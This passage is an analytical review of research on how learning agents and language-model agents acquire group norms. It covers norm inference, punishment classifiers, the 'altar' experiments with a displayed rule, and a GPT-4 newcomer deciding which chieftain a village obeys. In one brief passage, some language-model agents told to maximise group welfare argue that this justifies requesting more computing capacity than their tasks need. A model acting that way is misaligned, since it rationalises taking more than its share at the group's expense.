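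The learner made the opposite mistake about the farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed to do so in time. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. It took the failures as evidence that no such norm existed, because it could not distinguish a farmer who tried and failed to pay from one who had no duty to pay.

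Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also compared groups whose experienced members followed all five norms with groups whose experienced members followed none. They measured the combined reward of all four agents and the share of apple fields that had dried out. The groups with norms earned more, and their total reward kept rising. Few of their fields dried out, while the share of dried-out fields rose quickly in the groups without norms.

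Bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect, possibly because the apples that agents left to protect the field went uneaten. The norm of cleaning the river helped much more, since it let apples grow back faster everywhere. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, so this comparison mostly measures the value of following good norms and does not show how much of that value depends on a newcomer's ability to infer them.

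### Passing norms on and starting from nothing

The researchers simulated groups of six agents, two in each role, to test whether norms could outlast the agents that brought them. Three agents knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a new agent with the same role and no particular beliefs replaced it, and this continued for three generations.

A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from five other agents but could learn a cleaner's duty only from the one other cleaner.

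The way agents dealt with uncertainty made this worse. In this experiment, each agent drew a new set of norms every ten steps, choosing each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that it has to clean the river and needs two such periods to do it. It will keep the norm through both draws only 64 per cent of the time. In the other cases it goes back to picking apples, and the newcomer watching it sees that a cleaner has left the river uncleaned. Eventually even agents that had followed the obligations stopped believing in them.

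Norms also arose in groups of three learners that began without any. With 68 possible norms, each at a probability of 0.05, an agent initially follows three or four at random. The others see it give something up and take this as evidence of a norm, which makes them more likely to follow that norm too. Within 300 steps, the agents usually agreed on some norms. This resembles the bandwagon effect in the berry game, but it works through compliance alone.

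Many of the resulting norms were useless or harmful. Two of the three most common ones forbade agents to move when the river was more than 55 or 60 per cent dirty, which is when it most needs cleaning. The third was useful and required egalitarians to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms partly to the built-in penalty for violating a norm, which keeps agents obedient even when the norm doesn't benefit them. They expect better results from agents that consider whether a norm is worth following.

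### If sanctions were rare or private

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents need to see punishments, but they do not start by assuming that the group has a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do not need punishment, because they assume that a shared norm exists and their designers made them want to obey it.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the effect of less public punishment in the cleaning game by training each classifier only on the punishments its own agent had observed. These groups still did better than groups without the classifier, but worse than groups with the full record. Each agent had fewer examples to learn from, and two agents could have seen different ones.

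Punishment can also become rare because it works. In both games, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps while the agents' behaviour continued to develop. When they kept training the classifiers in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. They suggest two reasons. Once nobody breaks a norm, the classifier gets no new examples of violations and may lose its ability to recognise them, so the old behaviour returns. Alternatively, stray hits on cooperative agents may train the classifier to treat cooperation as deserving punishment.

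Stopping the training solves this problem but leaves agents with fixed ideas about what to punish. If a disease killed the blue berries, agents in a blue group would still receive internal rewards for enforcing the old norm. A posted rule does not fade when violations stop, and whoever controls it can change it at once. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents built like language models, associating explicit norms with adapting to the present context and implicit ones with long-term memory.

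These agents could also learn the correct colour from a posted rule before anyone had fired a shot, and that colour could be red or green instead of blue. The rule would not give them a reason to punish, because that reason comes from the internal reward. It would not necessarily make them plant that colour either, because they comply to avoid being hit.

An experiment with people suggests that stating a penalty may be a poor substitute for letting others see it imposed. Xiao and Houser (2006), in *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, had groups of four play 30 rounds of a public goods game with 10 experimental dollars each per round. In two versions, the lowest contributor in each round had a 50 per cent chance of losing up to 10 per cent of that round's earnings. Everyone knew the odds and how the experimenters calculated the penalty.

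The penalty was too weak to deter a selfish player. If the other three players contributed everything, a player who contributed nothing earned $25 and lost an average of $1.25 to the penalty, while a player who contributed everything earned only $20. In one version, only the punished player learned of the penalty. In the other, the whole group learned that someone had lost money and how much, but not who.

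When punishment was private, people contributed less in every round than people did without punishment. By the last round they were giving about a fifth of their money, compared with a third without punishment. When punishment was public, they gave more than the group without punishment in 26 of the 30 rounds, and their contributions hardly fell until near the end. Xiao and Houser also tried private punishment that was certain in every round, and the results were almost the same as with a 50 per cent chance.

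They conclude that seeing somebody punished reminds people of the norm. Each version had only six groups, and the instructions explained how the penalty worked but not what people ought to give, so stating an obligation might have had more effect. But people in both versions had the same information about the rule and everyone's contributions, and cooperation held up only where they could also see the rule enforced.

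Messages can reduce the need for penalties if penalties remain possible. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated a pandemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, with a norm that infected agents should stay out of public places. Healthy agents could force violators into quarantine. In some groups, they could also warn a violator of the penalty or hint at their disapproval, for example by acting coldly. Norms emerged faster with warnings and hints, and agents received fewer negative sanctions, even though the researchers kept the amount of communication comparable across groups. The result depends on how agents interpret messages. The designers had them count a warning as half a real penalty and a hint as 30 per cent of one, and every message was honest.

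Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner would learn just as well if sanctions became private, because it never observes them. It would struggle if behaviour became private or if too few agents still followed the norm. It also needs to make good use of other agents' compliance, which today's language models hardly do, according to *NormGym*.

A posted list of rules could prevent most of this learner's mistakes. The learner would know that the farmer has to pay the cleaner, however often the farmer fails to, and it could ignore the nine or so rules that nobody follows. A newcomer could read about a cleaner's duties instead of watching the only other cleaner.

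The list would still have to match what people do. Suppose a posted ban on taking a neighbour's apples raised the learner's initial belief in that norm from 0.05 to 0.95. If the learner then saw eight agents in a row take a neighbour's apples, its belief would drop below 0.5, using the numbers from the earlier example.

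## The altar experiment: showing learning agents the rule

Agents that infer norms from behaviour can obey rules that nobody follows, and those that learn from punishment have to wait until somebody punishes. Displaying the rule could avoid both problems. Rakshit Trivedi, Gillian Hadfield and five co-authors tested this in *Altared Environments*, a paper presented at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. In the berry-planting game, they rewarded agents for enforcing one colour and compared groups that could look up the approved colour with groups that had to infer it.

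### Why put the rule on the map

Developers usually train AI systems to behave well using human judgements or a written list of principles. Trivedi and colleagues expect this to fall short because nobody can write down all of a society's norms, the norms keep changing, and people disagree about them. AI developers also lack the legitimacy to choose norms for everybody else. Human groups have institutions that state the rules and members who enforce them, so they don't need to give each member a fixed set of values. The researchers would therefore rather build agents that can learn what a group approves of and adjust to it. Like Hadfield and Weingast, they expect a single recognised authority to help members keep punishing the same things as conditions change.

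Earlier researchers mostly tried to make learning agents cooperate by changing their rewards. Some made agents more altruistic or concerned with reputation, and Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded agents for punishing as the group does. Trivedi and colleagues instead used ordinary self-interested learners and added an altar to their environment, a patch of ground that displays the approved colour. The name refers to the idea that people developed sacred places as authoritative sources of rules.

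The researchers predicted that a group with an altar would learn in three phases:

1. Agents learn to recognise the colour on the altar and connect it with the points they gain or lose by punishing.
2. They learn to punish the right agents, meaning those who plant another colour or plant nothing.
3. Because of this punishment, agents learn to plant the approved colour.

If all this happens, few agents free ride and the map becomes a monoculture. The researchers hypothesized that a group with an altar would reach that state faster, and with smaller losses, than a group with a hidden rule.

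### Sixteen agents and a patch of red

Sixteen agents played episodes of 2,000 steps. Eight preferred red berries, eight preferred green and none preferred blue. As in Vinitsky and colleagues' version of the game, an agent showed the colour it had last planted and might turn grey after eating.

Any agent could fire a beam at another, which cost the target 10 points. The three conditions differed in what the punisher received and what the agents could see:

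| | Punisher hits a red agent | Punisher hits any other agent | Approved colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | None |
| Hidden rule | −10 | +10 | Red, not displayed |
| Altar | −10 | +10 | Red, displayed |

Under both rules, an agent lost 10 points for firing at another agent and earned 20 for a correct hit, a net gain of 10. The scheme came from the foraging simulation, whose designers also rewarded punishment.

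The altar was a three-by-three block of squares in the centre of the map and showed red berries. Agents in this condition had a memory slot that started empty. When an agent stepped onto the altar, the slot filled with the altar's picture, which then became part of what the agent saw. At the start of training, agents had not yet learned any link between the picture and the points for punishing.

Each agent learned independently from its own observations and points, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). This standard training method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits how much behaviour changes in one update. The neural networks were small, with two layers of 64 and 256 units, and learned from stretches of 100 steps.

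### Two red maps

Under free sanctioning, agents never settled on a colour and earned less reward than agents in the other two conditions. With either a hidden rule or an altar, trained agents had turned more than 95 per cent of the map red by the middle of an episode. A group could therefore reach a monoculture without seeing the rule, as long as the game rewarded agents for enforcing it.

The groups with an altar still earned more throughout training. Trivedi and colleagues also show pictures of the map after 50, 100, 200 and 400 rounds of training, and the altar map is redder each time. By round 400, most agents with an altar had stopped free riding and planting other colours, while several agents under the hidden rule were still doing one or the other.

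The conditions differed most in how agents punished. In both, agents learned to stop hitting red agents. With the altar, correct sanctions rose during training, but when the rule was hidden, agents largely stopped sanctioning anyone. Agents also often fired at empty ground, which carried no penalty, so the researchers counted those shots separately.

The researchers conjecture that the altar helped agents work out whom to punish, and that better punishment then made it easier to learn to comply. They think continued punishment matters because agents might stop planting once the map is red.

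It is less clear how the altar groups kept their lead in earnings late in training. If both maps are over 95 per cent red halfway through an episode, berries ripen at nearly the same speed on both from then on, so the difference could come from the first half. Every episode starts with an even mix of colours, and a group gains by turning the map red early. Suppose one group takes 300 steps to turn the map completely red, another takes 600, and the red share rises steadily in both. Over 2,000 steps, the first group gets 95 per cent of the berries that a map kept entirely red from the start would yield, and the second gets 90 per cent, so the first gets about 6 per cent more.

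Punishing free riders matters much less once the map is red. A berry plant changes colour only when a player replants it, so a player who stops planting at that stage does little harm. Yet agents with an altar imposed the most correct sanctions at this stage, even though most of them were complying. In the foraging simulation, by contrast, punishment of violators fell once agents had learned to comply.

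Grey agents may explain this. On a nearly uniform map, even willing planters can turn grey, a problem that Vinitsky and colleagues corrected in their version of the game. *Altared Environments* mentions only "some probability" of turning grey. Hitting a grey agent earned 10 points, as much as eating ten ordinary berries, so some of the correct sanctions may have been an easy way to earn points.

The altar groups' lead may also have been temporary. Each update used 32,000 steps of play, so if a round of training was one update, the agents had played about 13 million steps by round 400. The foraging agents trained for about a billion steps, and the advantage of an extra silly rule showed up only between 300 and 600 million steps.

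### What a punisher gains by knowing the colour

Suppose that an agent knows the group enforces one of three colours but not which one. It meets equal numbers of red, green and blue agents. If it hits all of them, it gains 10 points two times in three and loses 10 the rest of the time:

2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 points per encounter.

A third of its hits land on agents that have complied. If it knows the colour, it leaves those agents alone and hits the others:

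2/3 × 10 = 6.67 points per encounter.

Hitting everyone is profitable in this game, even for an agent that doesn't know the rule. If a quarter of the agents are grey and the rest are evenly split among the colours, an agent that hits everyone earns 5 points per encounter.

Knowing the rule doubles a punisher's income, but the punisher's knowledge matters even more to the agents who plant. If others punish everyone, a planter loses 10 points per encounter whatever colour it chose, so it has no reason to plant red. It does have a reason when others know the rule, because it then loses those points only for planting another colour.

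Hitting everyone loses points once more than half of the agents comply. If 60 per cent are red, an agent that hits everyone loses 2 points per encounter, while an agent that hits only grey agents gains 4. This may be why the hidden-rule groups gave up punishing. An agent that has not learned to tell violators from compliant agents does best to stop firing when most of the group is red. Once it stops, it cannot learn that hitting grey agents still earns points.

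A good reasoner could easily work out the hidden rule, though. It could identify the approved colour by hitting an agent of one colour and, if that earned points, an agent of a second colour. On average this takes 1.67 hits, of which 0.67 land on a compliant agent. If all sixteen agents did this, they would make about eleven mistakes in total and then have nothing more to learn from the altar. A large benefit from the altar would therefore have to come from how slowly these particular networks learn and how many examples they need.

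### A sign that never changed

The altar showed red in every episode, so it is hard to see how it could have made that learning easier. An agent trained this way might learn to hit anyone whose colour differs from the altar's, or it might ignore the altar and learn to hit anyone who isn't red. Both habits earn the same points, so nothing in training favours the first. Agents with a hidden rule can also learn the second.

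Information theory measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty. If the altar showed each of three colours equally often, looking at it would give an agent log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, enough to identify one colour out of three. An altar that always shows the same colour gives zero bits. After hundreds of episodes under a red rule, an agent already expects the same rule in the next one, and visiting the altar doesn't change that expectation.

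One might expect the altar to make learning harder. To find out what it means, an agent has to hit others and see what happens to its points. That experience is enough to teach it to leave red agents alone, which is all that an agent with a hidden rule has to learn. An agent with an altar must also connect the points and the target's colour with the picture in its memory slot.

The memory slot itself might also explain the better results. Its picture never varied, but the slot was empty until an agent visited the altar and full afterwards. A full slot is more common late in an episode, so it gives the agent a rough sense of the time. That could be useful in a game where planting is worthwhile early and the map later turns red. These networks have only fully connected layers, so they retain nothing from one step to the next. The slot may have given agents with an altar a kind of memory that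 the others lacked.

The altar's position could also matter. Agents that went to the centre of the map would have met more often and had more chances to punish one another. A landmark may also help agents find their way if they see only part of the map. Either effect could change how they punish even if none of them read the altar's colour.

Chance is another possible explanation. *Altared Environments* does not give the number of runs or report any statistical tests. The foraging study trained fifteen populations under each set of rules, and Vinitsky and colleagues ran the planting game 20 times. Repetition is especially important here because early accidents can decide whether a group keeps punishing. Suppose half of all groups stop punishing, whether or not they have an altar. If researchers trained one group of each kind, the chance that the altar group kept punishing and the other stopped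 would be one in four. With three groups of each kind, the chance that all the altar groups kept punishing and all the others stopped would be one in 64.

Some simple tests, none of which the paper reports, would help separate these explanations. The researchers could switch the altar to green after training and see whether agents begin to spare green agents. They could train other groups with a blank altar, which would remove the colour but keep the landmark and the memory slot. They could also count visits. An agent that already knows the rule is red gains nothing by going to the altar, so visits should become rare as training goes on. If the colour changed from one episode to the next, knowing it would add 3.33 points per encounter in the earlier example, so an agent that gave up 10 points of berries to visit the altar would recover them in three encounters.

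An experiment with language models comes closer to isolating the effect of showing agents a rule. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. The system caps every request at 30, but only some agents can see the cap. Some of the models treated the visible cap as a target. When the agents' stated goal was to maximise social welfare, showing the cap increased cap-seeking among those that needed less than 30 by 5.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.0). When their goal was self-interest, requests for exactly 30 rose from none out of 256 to seven.

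Some of the agents told to maximise total welfare reasoned that this justified asking for more than their own tasks required. When several of them did so, the group shared its capacity less efficiently. For example, suppose four agents share 100 units, and two need 20 each while the other two need 30 each. If all four ask for 30, a system that shares capacity in proportion to requests gives each of them 25. Two agents then have 5 units they can't use, and the other two are 5 short. Showing agents a number can therefore change their behaviour even when enforcement stays the same, but the change may not help the group.

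### Sixteen separate reasons to follow the altar

In *Alignment is social*, a talk about this line of research, Hadfield (2025) explains that an altar is authoritative only because it is common knowledge among the agents that everybody else will consult it when deciding whom to punish. People look to a supreme court for the same reason.

The agents in the 2024 experiment did not need such knowledge, because the game rewarded each of them separately for enforcing the rule. If fifteen of them had ignored the altar, the sixteenth would still have gained 10 points for every non-red agent it hit. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, by contrast, a buyer who starts a boycott loses money unless the other buyer joins.

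The experiment therefore tests whether a display helps agents discover a rule that the game already enforces through its scoring, not whether it helps them coordinate with one another. A small change to the scoring could test coordination. The game could deduct 10 points for every hit and award 20 only if a second agent soon hit the same target. An agent would then expect to gain from punishing only if it thought another agent would join in more than half the time. Agents that could see the altar and had learned that others use it would have reason to expect this.

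### What the reward curves leave out

Trivedi and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of the agents' rewards, averaged over episodes. Their curves include the points agents earn by eating and the 10 points a target loses when punished. They leave out everything the punisher gains or loses by punishing, so the rewards for punishing do not inflate the altar groups' welfare.

How much each sanction costs the group depends on what one counts:

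| Change in the group's total | Correct sanction | Incorrect sanction |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper's curves | −10 | −10 |
| Counting all points | 0 | −20 |
| Counting all costs but not the reward of 20 | −20 | −20 |

If all points count, leaving out the points punishers gain and lose understates how well the altar group did, because its agents imposed more correct sanctions. But the designers supplied the 20-point reward, and a human group might not have it. If we count the points punishers lose but not this reward, the altar group's lead shrinks by 10 points for every extra sanction its agents impose. Suppose the altar group leads by 300 points per episode on the paper's measure. After this correction, it would lead by 100 points if it imposed 20 more sanctions than the hidden-rule group, but trail by 100 if it imposed 40 more.

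The comparison with free sanctioning is also confounded, because agents in that condition had neither a rule nor any reward or penalty for punishing. The better results under the hidden rule could come from the rewards and penalties as a whole, including the penalty for hitting the wrong agent, which discourages random firing. An additional group that lost 10 points for every hit and never received a reward could have shown how much of the improvement came from that penalty alone.

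The total also doesn't show how the agents shared the gains. A green altar would double what each berry is worth to the eight agents that prefer green and halve it for the eight that prefer red, without changing the total. The researchers' measure of welfare therefore gives no reason to prefer either colour, although the choice matters a great deal to the agents.

### An altar that shows blue

The researchers chose a colour that half of the agents liked. If all sixteen eat equally, a berry is worth an average of 1.5 points on a red map and 1 on a blue one. Many of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on blue by accident, and an altar set to blue could lead a group to the same result. The game would give agents 10 points for hitting anyone who wasn't blue, so they would have the same reasons to enforce and obey the rule as with the colour the researchers chose. The map could be just as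 uniform and the sanctions just as accurate, but the group would earn a third less than it could, and only the rewards would show the loss.

A group with an imperfect custom can do as well as one that perfectly obeys a poor rule. For example, a group without an altar might turn two thirds of the map red and leave the rest green. Berries would then ripen at two thirds of full speed and be worth 1.5 points on average, giving the group the same 1 point as a complete blue monoculture. If the group turned any more of the map red, it would do better than the group with the blue altar.

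Agreeing on blue is still better than no agreement, but the rule could be worse. If the altar showed grey as the approved color and the game rewarded agents for hitting planters, the map would stay mixed and any agent that tried to improve it would lose 10 points.

The agents have no way to reject such a rule. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers stop boycotting when the rules no longer protect them, whereas these agents are rewarded for punishing even if none of them likes the approved colour. The experiment shows that a group can benefit from an altar when somebody has chosen a good rule for it, as the researchers did here before training began.

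### Apples, and an altar that changes colour

Trivedi and colleagues describe their experiment as a simple setup meant to lay the groundwork for later research. The information on the altar was fixed, and they suggest changing the approved behaviour within an episode or from one episode to the next. They expect agents that have learned to read an altar to adapt quickly to new worlds that have one, and they encourage other researchers to build such institutions into their simulations.

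Hadfield and colleagues presented a later version of the experiment, in which the altar changes, in a tutorial at the end of 2024. This version uses another standard game, Commons Harvest, in which seven agents collect apples from six patches. Apples grow back depending on how many others remain within a distance of 2, and a patch can be permanently depleted. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group loses if everyone does.

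The patches form a red, a blue and a green zone, and only one zone is open for harvesting at a time. The game selects it at random, with probability proportional to the number of apples in each zone. When the open zone runs low, the game selects again and the altar changes colour. If all the zones are too depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire, meaning that nobody should harvest for a while. Agents have to visit the altar to see what it shows. An agent again loses 10 points when it punishes and gains 20 if its target was harvesting in a closed zone. The target loses no points but leaves the game for 25 steps.

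The researchers compared groups with and without an altar under the same changing rule. The groups with an altar had a significantly higher collective return and depleted significantly fewer apples. They also imposed more correct sanctions and fewer incorrect ones. The tutorial's slides list the work as under review and do not include the size of these differences.

A changing rule provides better evidence than the red altar could, because an agent that has memorised the old rule starts making mistakes when the rule changes. The altar therefore gives agents information that training alone cannot. The agents also learned to keep visiting it, as one would expect if they were using that information.

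The changing altar also gives agents information about where the apples are, because the game is more likely to open zones with more apples. Suppose the zones hold 40, 15 and 5 apples. The game then opens them with probabilities of 67, 25 and 8 per cent, and the open zone contains 51 per cent of all the apples on average, compared with 33 per cent for a zone picked at random. An agent could therefore use the altar to find food even if it had learned nothing about punishment. Groups with a hidden rule had neither the rule nor this information. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by adding a group that sees the number of apples in each zone but not which zone is open.

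Punishment also gives the apples time to grow back, because it removes one of the seven agents for 25 steps whether or not that agent broke a norm. If the groups with an altar punished more in total, some of the reduction in depletion may have come from having fewer agents on the map.

Hadfield and colleagues then ask whether agents can learn to "punish what's on the altar" instead of punishing those who eat a certain berry. They propose training agents in a game with poisonous berries and moving them to the harvest game, where the altar works in the same way but the forbidden acts are different. If the agents have learned what an altar is for, they should enforce the new rules sooner than agents without that training. The tutorial leaves this question open. In a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and two computer scientists list the same ability among those artificial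 agents will need. They write that agents should learn what enforcement has in common across groups and be able to find a group's source of rules and consult it when unsure.

In the 2025 talk, Hadfield still described the altar experiments as something the lab was looking at, but made a more ambitious claim. Hadfield suggested that a group's norms may be too hard to learn without an institution like the altar, especially if the group has many silly rules, because an agent can't work those out by asking what would be good for the group. The 2024 results do not support so strong a claim, since agents with a hidden rule also turned the map red. But those agents had only one rule to learn, and it never changed.

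Each of these experiments has a single altar, which always matches what the game rewards. Trivedi and colleagues also propose worlds with several institutions that may be unreliable or contradict one another. An agent in such a world would have to work out which institutions the rest of the group follows before relying on any of them.

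## Several chieftains: working out which authority a group obeys

The altar in *Altared Environments* always showed the colour that the game rewarded agents for enforcing, so agents had no reason to doubt it. Outside a simulation, people come across speed limits that drivers ignore, outdated notices, and officials who give conflicting orders, so they have to judge which rules others follow. In 2024, Sarkar and colleagues gave this problem to an agent run by the language model GPT-4. The agent joins a farming village called Skymeadow, where one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. It has to work out which chieftain, if any, the villagers obey.

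### A signal that works only if others follow it

The theory behind the experiment relies on correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) explains the concept with two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each loses 100.

Without a traffic light, the drivers have to choose independently, and there are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops, so the one who stops never gets anything. In the third, each driver stops with probability 100/101. Both then get 0 on average, and they crash about once in 10,000 crossings.

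Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, chosen at random each time. If both obey it, they each get 0.5 on average and never crash, which they could not achieve by choosing independently. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so going earns 1 instead of 0, while a driver who sees red expects the other to go, so going would lose 100. This is a correlated equilibrium because each driver does best by obeying the light, whatever it shows, as long as the other does too.

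That proviso is essential. If the other driver runs red lights with probability *q*, going on green earns an average of

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 100 = 1 − 101*q*.

Once *q* exceeds about 1 per cent, a driver does better to stop even on green, although the light itself works as before.

In the sanction game, where players choose what to punish, a chieftain's announcement takes the place of the light. Suppose a villager who criticises an offender together with others gains 1, perhaps because the offender gives in, while a villager who criticises alone loses 2 in the quarrel. If Chieftain Ophilia calls for apples and the others criticise anyone who picks plums, a villager gains by joining them and loses by criticising apple-pickers. If the others follow a rival, Chieftain Bram, who calls for plums, the villager gains by criticising apple-pickers instead. The group can coordinate its criticism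 on either announcement, and a newcomer cannot tell from the wording which one it follows.

A correlated equilibrium also need not solve the group's original problem. For that, Sarkar and colleagues require the sanctions to make an otherwise profitable departure from cooperation unprofitable. A chieftain who got all the villagers to criticise green hats would coordinate their criticism perfectly without improving the harvest.

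### Two questions and a set of weights

Sarkar and colleagues equipped the newcomer with a normative module, which adds several steps before it acts:

1. The language model proposes possible actions, such as harvesting plums.
2. The module asks the model whether the community would criticise each action.
3. It also asks whether each chieftain would criticise the action.
4. It shifts weight towards the chieftains whose verdicts match the community's.
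5. The newcomer chooses an action that it expects to bring little criticism, relying most on the chieftains with the most weight.

The fourth step uses a method from *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) for a learner who has several advisers and does not know which of them is reliable. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) describes a simple version. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and the learner accepts the prediction with more total weight behind it. Once the answer is known, the learner halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

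Sarkar and colleagues do not state by how much their module reduces a weight, so this example uses Charikar's half. Ophilia calls for apples and Bram for plums, and the newcomer sees how the villagers react to three harvests:

| Someone picks | Ophilia's rule implies | Bram's rule implies | The villagers | Ophilia's weight | Bram's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plums | Criticism | No criticism | Criticise | 1 | 0.5 |
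| Bananas | Criticism | Criticism | Criticise | 1 | 0.5 |
| Apples | No criticism | Criticism | Say nothing | 1 | 0.25 |

Ophilia now has 80 per cent of the weight, so the newcomer expects criticism for picking plums and none for picking apples. The bananas made no difference, because both chieftains forbid them. Only acts on which the chieftains disagree can help the newcomer work out which one the group obeys.

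Charikar proves a limit on how often such a learner can be wrong. If there are *n* advisers and the best of them makes *m* mistakes, the learner makes at most

2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*)

mistakes. If the villagers always follow one of the chieftains, the newcomer makes at most 2 wrong predictions with two chieftains, 7 with eight and 24 with a thousand. This is a good reason to look for an authority instead of learning each rule separately. In a village with a hundred rules, a newcomer without an authority to consult might have to see somebody break every one of them. Once it knows whom the villagers obey, it can look up the rest.

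The guarantee is useless if the villagers obey nobody. If even the best chieftain is wrong in 50 cases out of 100, the formula allows 122 mistakes, more than there are cases. On its own, the algorithm also cannot reject a lone chieftain, because that chieftain's vote is unopposed however small its weight becomes. One remedy is to add an imaginary adviser who always contradicts the chieftain. The module also has the language model's direct answer about what the community would criticise, but if the model misreads the villagers, the module will adjust the weights in the wrong direction.

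### One ignored chieftain, or one obeyed among several

The village grows apples, bananas, peaches, oranges and plums. At each time step the chieftains make their announcements, and the agents talk and then harvest. Sanctions are spoken criticisms, such as a complaint that somebody keeps disobeying Ophilia. The researchers scripted the villagers' behaviour. They told the newcomer to "be a good citizen" and said that the community does better if everyone harvests the same crop. They measured the newcomer's choices once its behaviour had settled, which took four to eight time steps, and compared them with those of a baseline newcomer that had no module. They ran every setting three times.

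In one experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers all picked another fruit and criticised anyone who picked apples. With only one villager, the newcomer with the module wrongly picked apples, and it did so more often when there were more kinds of fruit. With five villagers, it almost completely stopped picking them. The baseline newcomer kept picking a high proportion of apples even though nobody else did and the villagers criticised it.

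Sarkar and colleagues call the module's choice when there is one villager an error, but also reasonable, since the rest of the community is then one villager and one chieftain. By their own theory it is an error, because the villager criticises people for picking apples and the chieftain does nothing to those who refuse.

In the other experiment, several chieftains made announcements, but the villagers obeyed only the one who called for apples, picking apples and criticising anyone who didn't. The researchers varied the numbers of chieftains and villagers, and the newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting. The baseline newcomer often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

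The two experiments together rule out the possibility that the newcomer was simply biased toward apples or obeyed any chieftain it heard, because it would then have kept picking apples when the villagers disapproved of them. With enough villagers, the module did well both when apples were right and when they were wrong, so it must have responded to what the villagers did or said.

### Obeying the chieftain or copying the neighbours

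A newcomer could have scored just as well by copying the villagers' harvests and ignoring the chieftains. Language models are prone to copying. In *Reading the Room*, which tests later modules on unstated norms, the models also picked up habits that the group did not enforce.

Changing the announcement would help show whether a newcomer is obeying Ophilia or copying the others. If Ophilia switched from apples to oranges one morning, a newcomer that had learned to treat Ophilia as the authority could pick oranges at once, while one that copies would have to wait to see what the others picked. In the sample conversation that Sarkar and colleagues print, however, Ophilia calls for apples at every step.

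In the same conversation, the agents' criticism does not match their behaviour. At 8:00, all four pick bananas, defying Ophilia. At 8:30, they complain about people rushing to harvest apples, although none of them has done so. They also praise the elders' advice to harvest a variety of fruit while all picking the same kind. A newcomer could still gather from this talk that apples are unpopular.

It is also unclear which part of the module helped. Asking a language model whether its neighbours would object to an action might improve its choices even without the weights. A third kind of newcomer, with the questions but not the weights, could have tested this. With only three runs per setting, a failure that happens in a quarter of runs would be missed 42 per cent of the time, though the consistent result across many settings partly makes up for this.

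Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the module leads to higher group welfare, but their study does not measure welfare. They suggest that a shared crop might help because the village rotates its crops or gets a better price by specialising, but they modelled neither. In the simulation, no fruit has a value and critics lose nothing by criticising others. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine payoffs or the incentives to punish in any depth. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows how closely the newcomer conformed, and it would be just as high if the shared crop harmed the village.

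The villagers followed a script, so they also never tired of criticising or changed their minds about whom to obey. The experiment shows that a newcomer can identify an existing authority, but a village made up entirely of newcomers would have no authority to identify.

### Signs that are false, rival or out of date

Even an unreliable sign can help a newcomer at first. Suppose only one of five fruits is the right choice, and each of five villagers will criticize a newcomer that picks a wrong one. Each criticism is a loss of 1. A newcomer that guesses is wrong four times in five, so it loses 4 on average. One that trusts a sign with probability *q* of being right loses 5 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 4 if the sign is right more than one time in five.

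That advantage disappears once the newcomer has seen the villagers harvest and knows which fruit they approve of. If the sign is false, a newcomer that keeps trusting it loses 5 at every step, so the harm depends largely on how long people believe the sign. A newcomer that watches the villagers instead loses nothing more. The baseline newcomer in Skymeadow kept trusting a false sign.

Rival signs can do lasting harm if each has followers. Suppose there are six villagers, each criticism lowers its target's payoff by 1, and a farmer would gain 4 by picking plums instead of apples. If all six villagers follow Ophilia, picking plums brings six criticisms and the farmer loses 2 overall. If three of them switch to Bram, the farmer receives three criticisms for picking either fruit, so criticism no longer deters the farmer from picking plums and gaining the full 4.

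The 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same point in general terms, arguing that members of a group will punish the same acts only if the group has a single classification scheme. Several institutions can still coexist if each has its own area. A religious group in the United States may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children, and the federal constitution helps set that boundary. A newcomer in such a society should keep a separate weight for each chieftain on each subject. If villagers obey Ophilia about crops and Bram about clothes, a single weight for each chieftain would make both look unreliable, even though the villagers are consistent.

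The learner is also slow to adapt when a group stops following an authority with a long record of success. If Bram has been wrong ten times and Ophilia never, Bram's weight is 1/1,024. If the villagers then switch to Bram, Ophilia has to be wrong ten times before the two weights are equal.

Littlestone and Warmuth designed a variant for this situation that stops weights from falling too low. If Bram's weight can't drop below an eighth of Ophilia's, three mistakes by Ophilia bring them level. The limit on the learner's mistakes then depends on how often the best adviser changes, not on how long each one was best. But a few stray criticisms could also make the learner abandon an authority that the group still obeys.

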